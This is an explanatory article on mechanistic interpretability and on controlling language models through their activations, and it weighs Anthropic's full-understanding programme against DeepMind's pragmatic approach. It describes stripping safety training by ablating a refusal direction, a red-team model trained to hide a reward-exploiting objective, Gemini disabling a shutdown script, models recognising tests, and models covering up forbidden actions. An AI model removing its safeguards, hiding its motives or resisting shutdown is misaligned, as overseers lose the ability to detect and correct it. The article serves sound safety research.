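# Controlling AI models through their internal structure: the case for and against

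## How a model's internals can be read and changed

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the representations and computations inside it. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numerical weights that determine what the network does, and no one can read those weights like a program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. Control is one such goal. If researchers can find the internal state that accompanies a behaviour, such as refusing a request or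 flattering the user, they may be able to change the behaviour by changing that state, without rewording the request or retraining the model. How far this works, and how much of its success comes from understanding, is disputed.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Almost all current models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. It computes them afresh for each input, using weights that are set during training and then stay the same from one input to the next.

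Each layer holds a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that the vector for "she" can pick up something from the vector for "Marie" a few words earlier. The MLP then processes each token's vector by itself. Neither overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update, and the network adds the update to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work on a vector h in this way, leaving out a rescaling step:

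h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added to it. This running sum is the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a shared channel through which any component can influence any later one. Each component reads from and writes to its own part of the stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) charts a network's connections by looking for pairs of components where the part one writes to overlaps with the part the other reads from far more than chance would explain.

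The additive form matters for control because anyone with access to the activations can add their own vector to the stream, and later layers process it exactly as they would an update from the network's own components. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019 used in early experiments of this kind, the stream has 1,600 numbers for each token.

### Directions, features and superposition

Researchers first looked for meaning in single neurons, the individual units of an MLP. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but in language models these seem to be rare. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. Polysemantic neurons are poorly suited to controlling behaviour, because turning one up or down affects everything it takes part in.

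Directions have turned out to be more useful. A direction is a line in activation space along which some concept or tendency appears to vary, and it usually runs across many neurons. For example, in an older result on word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The dot product h·v measures how far an activation h extends along a direction v of unit length. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries.

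A feature is a component of the activations that seems to stand for one concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum:

h ≈ α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + α₃f₃ + …

Here each f is the direction of one feature, and each α is that feature's strength in the current text. Barez and colleagues consider this an approximation that holds in some settings, because some representations do not lie along straight lines.

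If features are directions, a space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 of them at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to keep track of far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present in most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

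*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive result means the first is present, a negative result means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme fails only when both occur together and cancel out, which seldom happens if the features are rare. If each occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, both occur together in one out of ten thousand.

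Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. When one feature is strongly present, its neighbours appear faintly present too, and changing an activation along one direction also changes the readings along the others. Superposition in large models remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons can also arise without it, in networks that have dimensions to spare. If the hypothesis is correct, some side effects of intervening on a feature follow from the overlap between directions.

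### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Researchers collect texts with known labels, for example true and false statements, record the activations each text produces, and train the classifier to recover the label. A linear probe computes w·h + b from the activations h and classifies the text as having the property when the result is above zero, so its weights w are a direction. Probes take little compute to train, but they find only properties that researchers have thought to label. They also detect only correlation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output, and they advise using probes only to generate hypotheses.

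A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write it in two steps:

a = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = aW_dec + b_dec

The first step gives every entry in the dictionary a strength, using a function σ that typically turns negative values into zero. The second step multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to approximate the original activation. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the entries, which pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers then name an entry based on the texts on which it is strongly active.

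The reconstruction loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when activations in GPT-4 were replaced with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget. A clear label for a feature also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting positions.

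A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. The best-known example involves induction heads, attention heads that work together to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. To find a circuit's components, researchers change part of the model's computation and observe how the output changes. In activation patching, they record a component's activations while the model processes "The capital of Italy is" and insert them into a run on "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test does not detect information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

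Patching already changes what a model does. Zhang and colleagues note that diagnosis and control use the same operation and differ only in purpose.

### Changing a model from outside and from inside

Developers usually control models from the outside. They can write a prompt that asks for the desired behaviour, or filter the output to block unwanted text. They also fine-tune models, which means training them further on examples or human ratings. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but developers specify only which outputs are better, and the optimisation algorithm determines which weights change. In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that the techniques used to control models were mostly unrelated to interpretability, though some drew inspiration from it.

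An internal intervention changes a model's activations, or selected weights, to alter its behaviour. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) conjectured that changing activations might bring out abilities that prompts cannot. For example, a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have everything it needs to write eloquent mathematics. But if its training text contained no such writing, an accurate imitator would give it a low probability, and there may be no prompt that produces it. Changing the activations might switch on both abilities at once. The paper's experiments tested simpler things than this.

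Most interventions begin with a direction in the model's activation space. The most common way to get one is the difference of means, which is the average activation over texts that have some property minus the average over texts that lack it.

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

A probe's weights or an entry in an SAE's dictionary can serve instead. With a direction in hand, the simplest intervention adds some multiple of it to the stream while the model runs:

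h → h + a·v

This is the basic form of steering, and the number a sets its strength. Turner and colleagues' version, activation addition, makes a vector from only two prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. With the result added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, put wedding-related words into more than 90 per cent of the model's completions, compared with about 2 per cent without it.

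Weddings were a favourable case. On a range of other topics, and with another measure of success, steering made the model discuss the target 5 to 20 per cent more often, but not for "art". In a test on toxic language, steering lowered the toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

To take a direction out rather than add to it, one subtracts from the activation its own component along that direction, with v scaled to unit length:

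h → h − (h·v)v

Researchers call this projection or directional ablation. Afterwards h·v equals zero whatever it was before, so the activation carries no information along v. Clamping is more flexible. It holds a feature at a chosen strength c, whatever the input. If the feature's direction is f and its present strength is α, the change is

h → h + (c − α)f

Setting c high keeps the feature strongly active throughout, and setting it to zero switches the feature off.

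All these operations last only as long as someone keeps applying them. Editing weights makes a change permanent. In the form that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers pick out a small set of weights w that seem to matter for a behaviour, freeze all the others, and train only the chosen ones:

w → w − η∇L

L measures how badly the model does on the new task, ∇L is the slope of L with respect to the chosen weights w, and η is the step size. This method differs from ordinary fine-tuning in which weights it changes, and how precisely it targets the edit depends on that choice.

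### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations had just two numbers. Formal texts produce (3, 1) on average, and informal texts produce (1, 1). The difference of means is (2, 0). Dividing it by its length, 2, gives the unit direction for formality, v = (1, 0). In this toy case, formality happens to lie along the first coordinate.

A text with the activation (2, 2) is halfway between the two averages in formality. Adding 1.5 along v gives (3.5, 2), which is more formal than the average formal text. Removing the direction from (2, 2) gives (0, 2), because h·v is 2 and the operation subtracts that amount along v.

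Informal texts average 1 on this coordinate, so the second result, which sets it to zero, does not represent "informal". Zero is as far below the informal average as that average is below the original text's value, and may put the activation in a region that no ordinary text produces. Someone who wants informality would instead clamp the coordinate to 1, which gives (1, 2). Zhang and colleagues accordingly list zero, the mean and a chosen target as separate replacement values. The mean over an equal mixture of formal and informal texts is 2, the same as this text's value, so replacing the coordinate with the mean would leave the text unchanged.

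The same example also shows interference. Suppose politeness has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which also has unit length and overlaps with formality. The original activation (2, 2) has a politeness value of 2.8, which becomes 3.7 after the addition along v and 1.6 after the removal. Both interventions targeted only formality, so the changes in politeness are off-target effects, which are changes that an intervention was not meant to cause. In a real model with thousands of overlapping features, the researcher has no list of which ones to check.

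Zhang and colleagues organise applied interpretability into a sequence they call "locate, steer, and improve". Localisation finds the components or directions involved in a behaviour, using methods such as probes, patching and circuit discovery. Steering, which they define to include weight edits, acts on what localisation has found. Improvement is the practical gain, such as a model that is safer, more capable or cheaper to run. Their survey tags more than 200 papers by method. They acknowledge that the field has no standard test for localisation, and that many applications rely on a single localisation method with no guarantee that it has picked out the components that best control the behaviour.

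### The refusal direction

A study of refusal, a safeguard trained into chat models, did more than any survey to make the practical claim prominent. Developers fine-tune these models to follow harmless instructions and refuse harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined how this training affects the activations of 13 open-weight chat models, whose weights anyone can download, inspect and alter. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and had undergone different kinds of safety training.

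In all 13 models, the researchers found a single direction that governed refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but with the direction removed they refused fewer and gave unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse those. For example, Gemma 7B normally listed three benefits of yoga for physical health when asked, but with the direction added it declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

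The effect of adding the direction is evidence that removing it does not stop refusals merely by damaging the model. A sufficiently broken model refuses nothing, but damage would not explain why adding the same direction produces fluent refusals of innocent questions. The researchers also checked for damage directly. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics moved by no more than 1.5 percentage points after a permanent version of the change. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That may be a true off-target effect, or it may reflect the test's subject matter, since Arditi and colleagues observe that its questions on misinformation and stereotypes come close to what models refuse to discuss.

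They concluded that studying a model's internals can yield practical methods for changing what it does. They also called safety training brittle, because such a simple change could undo it in every model they tried. This would interest anyone who wants a model without safeguards. Sharkey and colleagues connect the finding with other evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits to structures a model already has. If so, the change was easy as much because the safeguard was shallow as because the tool was powerful.

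The paper presents its finding as an existence proof and warns that it might not extend to untested models, especially larger and proprietary ones. It does not establish what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes its effect, but the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. There may also be more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and declining a task the model cannot do, and finds that they have distinct directions. Steering along any of them still leads to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

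### Reading, changing and understanding

People who cite the refusal result often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that researchers can read a model's internals, that they can change them to good effect, and that the changes work because researchers understand the internals.

Reading is the best supported of the three. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple linear probes could predict almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear, but standard safety training failed to remove it.

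The wedding vector and the refusal direction have also shown, beyond serious doubt, that interventions can change behaviour. But an intervention can succeed for reasons that researchers have not identified. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. At the lower levels, the claims are that a network's activations contain the feature and that a given kind of decoder can recover it. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the researchers have in mind. The sixth and most demanding is that the account of the feature predicts what will happen in cases it was not fitted to. Steering experiments often show that behaviour changes without establishing the pathway.

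The third claim is the hardest to establish, and the founding examples support it only in part. Turner and colleagues chose the layer and strength of their vectors by trying different settings. Arditi and colleagues tested many candidate directions and kept the one that performed best. Both teams relied on the general idea that networks represent concepts as directions, and would hardly have known what to try without it. But neither needed to know which computation produces the direction or how later layers use it. The refusal study does offer one piece of evidence of the more demanding kind. Arditi and colleagues also examined a known attack, a string of apparent nonsense that makes a model comply when a user appends it to a harmful request. They found that the string suppresses the same direction by drawing the relevant attention heads away from the request. The direction helped to explain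 something it had not been chosen to explain, although the analysis covered only one string in one small model.

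## The case that understanding comes first and control follows

Arditi and colleagues found a way to control a model's refusals without knowing how the model computes them. Supporters of more ambitious interpretability research expect AI systems to become far more capable and autonomous, and they argue that people will be able to control such systems reliably only if they first understand them in depth. The best-known statement of this view is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.

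### The argument

Amodei starts from the fact that training, not a programmer, determines how a language model works. He borrows Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for that growth, but they have no design that they could check in advance to rule out bad behaviour, or consult when a model behaves oddly.

Testing a model covers only the inputs that someone thinks to try. People find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, by trying them one at a time. Deception is even harder to detect, because a deceptive model would behave well when tested. Amodei compares behavioural tests for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it.

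Amodei proposes something like an MRI scanner for AI. Developers would scan a finished model for tendencies to lie or seek power, flaws that jailbreaks exploit, and other weaknesses. They would try to fix these problems with the usual training methods, then scan again to see whether the training had worked. The second scan matters because retraining can stop a bad behaviour either by removing the tendency behind it or by teaching the model to hide it. Behavioural tests could give the same result in both cases, but an accurate scan would show the difference. This works only if retraining has not also changed how the tendency appears on the scan, a difficulty that arises whenever developers use a model's internals to guide training.

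In this plan, control comes mostly from diagnosis. Amodei mentions direct intervention, which he likens to "zapping a precise part of someone's brain", but the treatment he describes is ordinary training, informed by what the scan finds. Weak results from steering would therefore not refute his argument, which depends on how complete the scan is. A partial scan can find a problem if researchers come across the relevant feature, but to rule problems out they would need to examine nearly the whole model. Several of the benefits Amodei hopes for require ruling problems out, such as blocking all jailbreaks systematically or bounding a model's possible errors tightly enough for safety-critical work. This is why the programme aims at full understanding rather than a collection of useful findings.

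### From features to circuits

Olah began this line of research on image models, first at Google and then at OpenAI. The early work identified neurons that responded to cars or wheels, then traced how they were connected. A car detector, for instance, took input from wheel detectors active in the lower part of the picture. When Olah, Amodei and others founded Anthropic, they applied the same approach to language models and soon found polysemantic neurons, which they attributed to superposition. Sparse autoencoders helped them work around this problem. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features and used another AI system to label them. Some features were subtle, such as one for musical genres that express discontent.

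One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers amplified it and released the result as Golden Gate Claude, which brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This showed that the feature affected the model's output and that its label correctly predicted the effect. But the unwanted mentions of the bridge made it a poor example of precise control.

Tracing a model's circuits reveals more about how it reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced several circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model of the time. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A model could have given the same answer without this intermediate step, by memorising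 that Dallas goes with Austin. To test their account, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is stronger evidence than Golden Gate Claude. Amplifying a bridge feature made the model talk more about bridges, which shows only that the feature has an effect. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers changed a step in the middle of the computation, and the rest of the circuit turned the new state into the right capital, as their account predicted. That comes close to the fifth of Shi and colleagues' six levels, at which an intervention works through the proposed pathway. In the same paper, the researchers found that Haiku plans its rhymes. At the end of a line about grabbing a carrot, features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line, which ended with that word.

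Knowing how a feature connects to the rest of the network may also help people choose which features to change. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. If that holds widely, knowing these connections could replace some of the trial and error that went into earlier steering vectors.

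Amodei writes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million features would be at most about 3 per cent of them. Researchers had found, by hand, only a few of the millions of circuits he expects a model to contain. He acknowledges a gap between "abstract theory" and "practical value", and thinks it is too early for governments to mandate scans, since nobody could yet say what the law should require. A map of 3 per cent of a model's concepts can supply striking demonstrations, but it cannot support the conclusion that the model has no hidden tendency to deceive.

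### Looking for a planted objective

Anthropic's researchers ran an auditing game in 2025 to test whether their tools were useful in practice. A red team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and blue teams had to find the objective behind the model's odd behaviour. The objective was to please reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their flaws. The red team first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, from a harmless preference for recipes with chocolate to a harmful aversion to advising people to see a doctor. It then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing why.

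Three of the four blue teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. Amodei notes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

The game showed that auditors with inside access can uncover a motive that a model conceals. It is weaker evidence about interpretability itself, because the three successful teams also had the training data, which contained the fictional study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments that used AI agents as auditors. The agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, and failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have served mainly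 as a way to search for incriminating documents, which would be of little help with a real model whose bad tendency came from no particular document.

### Turning activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are Anthropic's attempt to read a model's internal state. The method starts with three copies of the same language model. The first stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second, the activation verbaliser, receives one activation and describes it in ordinary English, in less than 500 tokens. The third, the activation reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. If it comes close, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

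To feed an activation to the verbaliser, the researchers write a fixed prompt asking for an explanation and insert the activation where one token's vector would normally go. The verbaliser then writes its description z. The reconstructor reads z, and a final learned step converts its own internal state into a guess, ĥ, at the original activation h. Training tries to make the average error small:

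L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor can learn this directly, because the right answer is known. The verbaliser has no correct description to copy, so it learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to accurate reconstructions. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

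Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did turn to gibberish while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems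 to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. But training on the summaries means that NLA descriptions begin as one model's guesses about another's internal processing, and the researchers acknowledge that this adds biases they have not measured.

### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used NLAs when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data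 and found such examples.

This case follows Amodei's plan closely. The NLA's reading of the model's internals gave an early, specific hint of the cause without anyone asking for it, and other evidence confirmed the diagnosis. The diagnosis pointed to correcting the data, with no need for steering. The case doesn't prove that the reading was necessary, since someone puzzled by the Russian replies might have searched the data for Russian replies to English prompts.

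In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave that answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch without planning to mislead. A separate circuit analysis also indicated that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's result. From the outside, the response might look like deliberate concealment, but a model that trusts its own arithmetic too much needs different training from one that is inclined to lie.

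The most consequential finding concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It declined, and in some runs it did not mention suspecting a test, but NLA descriptions of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16 per cent of runs in a test of destructive coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The figure was below 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude's website.

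No one can check these figures against what the model actually recognised, so the researchers tested whether measured awareness changed when it should. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and it rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from recognising a test. The absolute values are less reliable. A conversation counted as showing awareness if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed it, which is an arbitrary threshold. The method also misses some cases, because in the blackmail scenario the NLA flagged awareness less often than the model openly stated it.

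Anthropic returned to the auditing game with NLAs, again using AI agents as auditors. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, while agents with other tools, including SAEs, did so in fewer than 3 per cent. The comparison supports the claim that a model's internals hold information that is hard to get from its behaviour. But Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment, and a success rate of at most 15 per cent is too low for a dependable scanner. The result also depended on the layer used, as an NLA trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the motive behind them.

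### Errors, costs and a change of method

NLA descriptions also contain made-up details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims recurring over several tokens were also more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm anything important by another method. It is easy to catch a false claim about the text, but it may be harder to catch one about the model's reasoning, which is what auditors care about most.

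The method also takes a lot of computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so Anthropic's researchers cannot run one over every token of a long conversation or use it to watch a large model throughout training. Linear methods need far less computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such method, the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts represented at a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. Some positions give very noisy values that spoil the average, so the new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In preliminary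 tests, the new version identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

Researchers can also use descriptions to intervene on a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6, edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse" and "carrot" became "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model along the difference between the two reconstructions. "Mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, though the steering succeeded only about half the time and some verses were garbled. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, where the researchers had trained the NLA at the layer in which the earlier circuit study had located the planning. The two models differ in other ways, so the choice of layer may not explain the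 different results, but they fit the view that knowing where a mechanism is makes it easier to control.

Even so, NLAs give the ambitious programme little support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbaliser as a black box. No one can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the verbaliser might infer things that the activation does not contain. It also doesn't describe the algorithm the model is running. The successes in the audit show that reading internals is useful, but not that researchers must first take a network apart into understandable pieces, as Olah's programme set out to do. If anything, they suggest that researchers can make useful diagnoses before then.

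### The 2027 goal and the 2026 change of priorities

Amodei's essay said that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. On this forecast, reliable diagnosis might arrive after the systems it was meant to examine. He also set Anthropic a nearer goal, that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted companies to invest more in interpretability, and he wanted the United States to restrict chip exports to China, partly to give the research more time.

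On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in its priorities (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main focus had been a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

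Part of the explanation is that models now misbehave in real-world use. In 2025 Amodei wrote that no one had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions. Lindsey reports that Claude and other models have since carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and interpretability researchers can now help answer that.

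Lindsey also worries that existing oversight methods are weakening. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers will need activation-reading monitors sooner than a complete science of neural networks could supply them.

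These reasons concern urgency, so they count mainly against the timetable. They don't imply that full understanding is impossible or that it would fail to bring control. But the timetable was part of Amodei's argument. He wanted understanding to come before very powerful systems, so a complete theory that arrived afterwards would be too late for his purpose. There is still time to meet the 2027 goal, though auditors that find a planted motive in at most 15 per cent of attempts are nowhere near meeting it. The change of course also weakens the idea that deep understanding has to come first, since the team most associated with that programme now expects to improve safety with partial readings. Amodei allowed for partial progress, writing that the race was not "all-or-nothing" and that each advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems.

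Work on the ambitious programme continues. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. His main example is InceptionV1, an image model from the field's early years. Researchers who studied it could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the architecture. He reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly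 interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a network's neurons directly, without first training an SAE to untangle them, and Amodei's 3 per cent would no longer be the right measure of progress. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds for large language models, researchers would still have to show that understanding the neurons lets them predict and prevent behaviour such as deception, which can depend on many neurons acting together.

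## The case for using partial understanding and judging it by results

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped to break whole networks down into understandable pieces. By July 2025 he had largely given up that hope. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he saw no way to reach a deep and reliable understanding of AI models before competition pushed companies to deploy very powerful ones. He had once seen interpretability as a long shot with enormous potential benefits, and now thought it likely to be moderately useful. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), published that December, describes the research strategy his team based on this view. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures whether its methods help with them, even when nobody can fully explain how the model works.

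The team says complete reverse engineering still looks far out of reach, but does not claim it is impossible. For instance, a larger SAE picks up concepts that a smaller one left in its reconstruction error. The team suspects that networks combine a legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers have made real progress on the legible structure but very little on the rest.

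Nanda accepts that partial knowledge cannot achieve Amodei's goal of ruling problems out. He told Wiblin that no field of safety research should expect to provide that kind of certainty. He thinks a moderately reliable way of finding deceptive models would still be very valuable as one of several imperfect safeguards.

### Proxy tasks and method minimalism

Nanda thinks researchers fool themselves easily, so his team ties its work to proxy tasks. These are objective tasks that researchers can try on today's models to measure progress towards a goal they cannot test yet. If the goal is to stop future models from recognising safety tests, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from recognising them. Proxy tasks can also measure how well researchers understand a model. A researcher with a hypothesis about how the model works can predict what an intervention will do and then try it.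 The auditing game with the hidden objective was a proxy task of this kind.

A poor proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every carefully planned lie. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the task but fail at the goal.

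Its other rule is method minimalism, which means turning to complicated methods only when simple ones fail. Nanda's team followed this rule when it investigated why Google's Gemini sometimes resisted being shut down. The researchers had given the model a series of maths problems and warned it that the machine would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. One of the researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested a conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown. The resistance disappeared when the prompt stated that shutdown mattered more than the task. The team never needed to try more elaborate techniques, which Nanda admitted to Wiblin was slightly embarrassing.

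### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nanda cites work by Anthropic as a case where working with internals did help. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, describes a test of 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence, and apparently get away with it. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous version, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80 per cent it said that it seemed to be in a test. The perfect score may therefore reflect better behaviour or a better ability to recognise tests.

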